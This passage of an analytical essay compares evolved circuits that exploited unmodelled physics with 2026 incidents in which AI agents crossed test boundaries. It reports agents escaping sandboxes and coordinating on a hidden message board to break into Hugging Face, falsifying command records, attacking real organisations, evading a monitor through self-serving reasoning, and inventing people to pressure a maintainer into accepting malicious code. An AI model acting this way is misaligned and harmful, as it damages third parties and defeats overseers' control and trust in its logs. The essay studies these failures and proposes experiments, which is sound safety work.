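A digital designer assumes that each cell is either on or off and affects other cells only through the wires. The evolved circuits broke both assumptions. Partway through the search, their outputs were irregular waves that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". To find out which cells mattered in the final circuit, he held cells' outputs constant and kept each change that didn't worsen performance. This left 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

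The circuit also depended on the chip's temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees that it was exposed to during the search. It began to make errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows.

Thompson thought the circuit might fail on a second chip of the same type, but he reported testing it only on a different region of the same chip. There the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. So the circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon, but the search could quickly fit a similar one to another piece.

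The population of circuits adapted while the search ran, but the finished circuit was not adaptive, since its settings never changed in use. The finished circuit resembles Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, which counts as an agent only together with the process that made it.

### An oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* described a similar search with ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz without a capacitor, the component that usually sets the timing. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency.

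Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They produced weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly, and Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The scoring method favoured this because Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. The radio signals also stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted.

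The switches and the board had become parts of the circuit, and its signal came from the room, although the experimenters had assumed that the circuit was only the ten transistors. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that measured them, because current was flowing to ground through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type could change the frequency by 30%.

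Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced such a radio. Whoever writes a simulation must decide which features of the surroundings to include and how each one affects the sensors, so an evolving agent can use only the influences the writer has included. Beer's circle-catcher, for example, could come to use an object's width because its simulation included width, but it could not have used radio waves because the simulation had none. Bird and Layzell did simulate the transistor circuits, including all the stray capacitance they expected to find, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate.

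A dualist model has the same limit, since it can't represent a physical system that acquires a new kind of percept. The modeller can add radio waves to the list of percepts only after finding out that the circuit uses them.

### Circuits that learn without a processor

In both experiments an ordinary computer ran the search, so the learning happened outside the circuit. Physicists have since built circuits whose own parts do the learning. Sam Dillavou and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported one in 2022, a network of resistors that adjust without a processor calculating the changes.

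Two resistors are enough to show how it learns. Suppose they are connected in series between a 1-volt supply and ground, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. A resistor's conductance, k, measures how easily current flows through it. If both resistors have a k of 1, the output is 0.5 volts, but the trainer wants 0.7 volts.

The circuit compares two states. In the free state, the trainer applies the input and lets the output settle. In the clamped state, the trainer holds the output a little closer to the target, say at 0.6. Each resistor then changes according to the voltage across it in the two states:

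change in k = (free voltage)² − (clamped voltage)²

| | Free voltage | Clamped voltage | Change in k | New k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper resistor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09 | 1.09 |
| Lower resistor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 | 0.89 |

The output is now 1.09/(1.09 + 0.89), or about 0.55 volts, closer to 0.7. Repeating the procedure brings it closer still, and the changes stop when the free and clamped states match. The rule is local because each resistor responds only to the voltage across itself, not to the rest of the network or the total error. Dillavou's group built two copies of the network, one for each state, so that small circuits at each pair of matching resistors could compare the voltages directly.

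One task was to sort irises into three species by the lengths and widths of their petals and sepals. The trained network was right more than 95% of the time. A later version built with transistors learned tasks that no network of plain resistors can do, such as giving a high output when exactly one of two inputs is high.

The word "software" may not refer to anything in such a network. Someone could apply it to the list of resistances, because a second network with the same layout and resistances would sort flowers the same way. But nothing in the circuit reads this list or follows it as instructions. The resistances determine the currents directly, so if heat changes a resistor, it changes how the network classifies flowers. An ordinary computer can usually get warmer without any change to its program, because its designers left a margin between the voltages that count as 0 and as 1. For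 the resistor network, "software" therefore names a pattern that people can copy, and how well the copy works depends on how closely the parts match. A functionalist can accept this, and so can Bennett, despite his attack on computational dualism.

Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022) go further in *Mind the matter*, a theoretical paper. They argue that the division between living "hardware" and cognitive "software" has become suspect, citing soft robots and active matter, materials whose parts use energy to move themselves. They regard life as a way of being organised, so they do not restrict minds to carbon. But they think a robot will care about what it does only if it is made of vulnerable material and must keep itself within limits it can survive. The resistor network doesn't meet this standard, because misidentifying an iris has no consequences for it.

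The network is also a counterexample to a simple version of Sahil's claim. Every resistor in it adapts, while Thompson's finished circuit does not adapt at all, yet the designers' equations describe the network well. Each resistor can respond in only one way, to a quantity the equations already include. Thompson's search could use anything that raised the score, including effects no one had thought of. Whether a system can try things the model omits seems to matter more than how much of the system adapts.

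### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Language models that act through tools have a great deal of this freedom. Developers test them in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's commands. In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had assumed two boundaries, one between the agents and the internet and one between each agent and the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one deliberate opening, an internal service from which agents could install software. All the agents shared this service, and it had limited internet access. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and to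 reach the internet.

Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used an unauthorised message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Together they reached stages that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Garrabrant's frames would represent this as a team that controls more than its members do separately, whereas OpenAI's test plan did not provide for agents acting as a team.

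OpenAI says that agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions were a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be primarily an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they had read a description of the test and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI was also mistaken about the boundary around the agents.

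Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that went furthest outside the test were therefore mostly working on tasks they could not solve.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had made the record of some of their commands false, always on a small scale. This weakens one advantage of the Cartesian cut, the narrow interface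 between a model and its runtime, which is that developers can record everything that crosses it.

### Simulations that were not simulated

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests.

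In three incidents, models reached real systems without having to break out of anything. In the first, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real one in four separate runs. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

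In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It revised this judgment in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added evidence that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw single results from the run, without the earlier transcript, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system.

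Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, since the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue with the task, with the word "simulation" as its excuse. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Sahil's simbox fallacy is the mistake of picturing a simulation as a sealed container. It is usually a human mistake, but the model's reasoning here had the same form.

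The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the incident that followed did not involve a sandbox flaw. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model failed to get protected information from a simulated network, so it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. In reviews published on 23 October, the institute found that the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

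### Whether better walls would have been enough

One way to understand these events is as ordinary engineering faults, in which somebody left a path open that a better-built boundary would have closed. This explanation needs no new theory of agency, and there is a lot of evidence for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. One of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in use by late August, improved with hindsight from the investigation, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic still holds that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

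The other way is to treat every boundary as a claim about the physical world that may be false and needs checking. On this view, a search threatens a boundary because it tries things the designer's model leaves out. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still got through by combining unknown flaws. It also rebuilt the shared service after an outage in early July, which wiped out an earlier message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, so for about six months both it and its supplier believed in a boundary that didn't exist.

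The two readings agree on most cases. Engineers can close any path they know of, but they can find unknown paths only by examining the real system. The table lists the boundary in each case and what might have protected it. The remedy for the radio is inferred from how the score worked.

| Case | Boundary assumed | What crossed it | What might have protected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Cells affect one another only through wires | Influence from unconnected cells, and heat | Scoring each design on about ten chips at different temperatures, as Thompson proposed |
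| Bird and Layzell's radio | The circuit is ten transistors | Radio waves from nearby computers | A longer measurement, which would have exposed the unstable frequency |
| OpenAI's test | Agents cannot reach the internet or one another | Messages and internet requests through a shared service | Separate services, monitoring and a way to give up on impossible tasks |
| Anthropic's tests | The exercise has no internet access | Attacks on real organisations through an open connection | Checking the connection before the test |
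| AI Security Institute's test | The model will use its internet access only for the exercise | An attack on a real software project | A model that keeps to the limits, or a filter on its actions |

Thompson proposed testing each circuit on ten chips rather than blocking the hidden influences between cells. A circuit that depended on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the other nine, so the search would tend to discard it. He admitted that this might not succeed, because no one can test a circuit under every combination of conditions.

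The case at the AI Security Institute is the hardest to describe as a faulty wall, because the test needed internet access and the connection was working properly. The failure was in a limit on how the AI would use that connection, which a dualist model treats as part of the policy, not the environment. Similarly, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold, without a stronger sandbox, when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. How well a boundary holds therefore depends partly on what is inside it, so engineers can't easily certify a sandbox once and then use it for every later model.

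### Whether crossings increase with adaptation

The best evidence that they do comes from OpenAI's training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test system and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Training then reinforced the probing. This evidence compares earlier and later versions of a similar system, so it is more informative than comparing a transistor circuit with a language model.

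Training can also make a system less likely to cross its boundaries. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, whereas the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company also found that more training on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. These results come from simulations, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Still, the results count against the idea that every gain in ability makes a system more likely to cross its boundaries. Adaptation makes a system better at whatever its training rewards, which may include getting past a boundary or respecting it.

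The choice of cases also exaggerates the danger. People write papers about circuits that turn into radios and news stories about agents that break into companies, but they seldom write about systems that stay within their boundaries. Half of the transistor runs produced an ordinary oscillator, but the experiment is famous because of the other half. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even at OpenAI, most of the agents never joined the message board, and some of those that found it refused to take part. METR (2026) published a rare negative result in August, in a short note at the top of a post about human attackers. An initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

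Some crossings also go unnoticed, which biases the record in the opposite direction. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, which its staff discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These figures do not show how often agents cross a boundary when they have the chance, because most runs gave the agent either no such chance or no reason to look for one.

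### A comparison that would separate the two readings

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to establish what safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Such an investigation can explain one failure, but finding out whether failures increase with adaptation requires an experiment that also counts the successes.

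Researchers could take one model at several stages of training and run each version many times in the same test environment, connected only to dummy systems. Only some of the tasks would have solutions. Before the first run, the engineers would list every channel they believed connected an agent to anything outside it. Afterwards they would count all the runs, including those without a boundary crossing, and note whether each crossing used a listed channel. They would then repair the environment and repeat the experiment.

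If the failures are ordinary faults, most crossings should use channels that the engineers knew about but had not properly secured. A few rounds of repairs should bring the number of crossings close to zero, and it should stay there when a later version of the model has more time to search. If the other reading is right, crossings should keep appearing through channels the engineers had not known about, and more searching should reveal more of these channels after each repair.

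The experiment would also need a version of the model trained to stop when a task seemed impossible. If that version stayed inside an environment that the others regularly left, the difference would come from what it had learned, because all the versions would face the same barriers.
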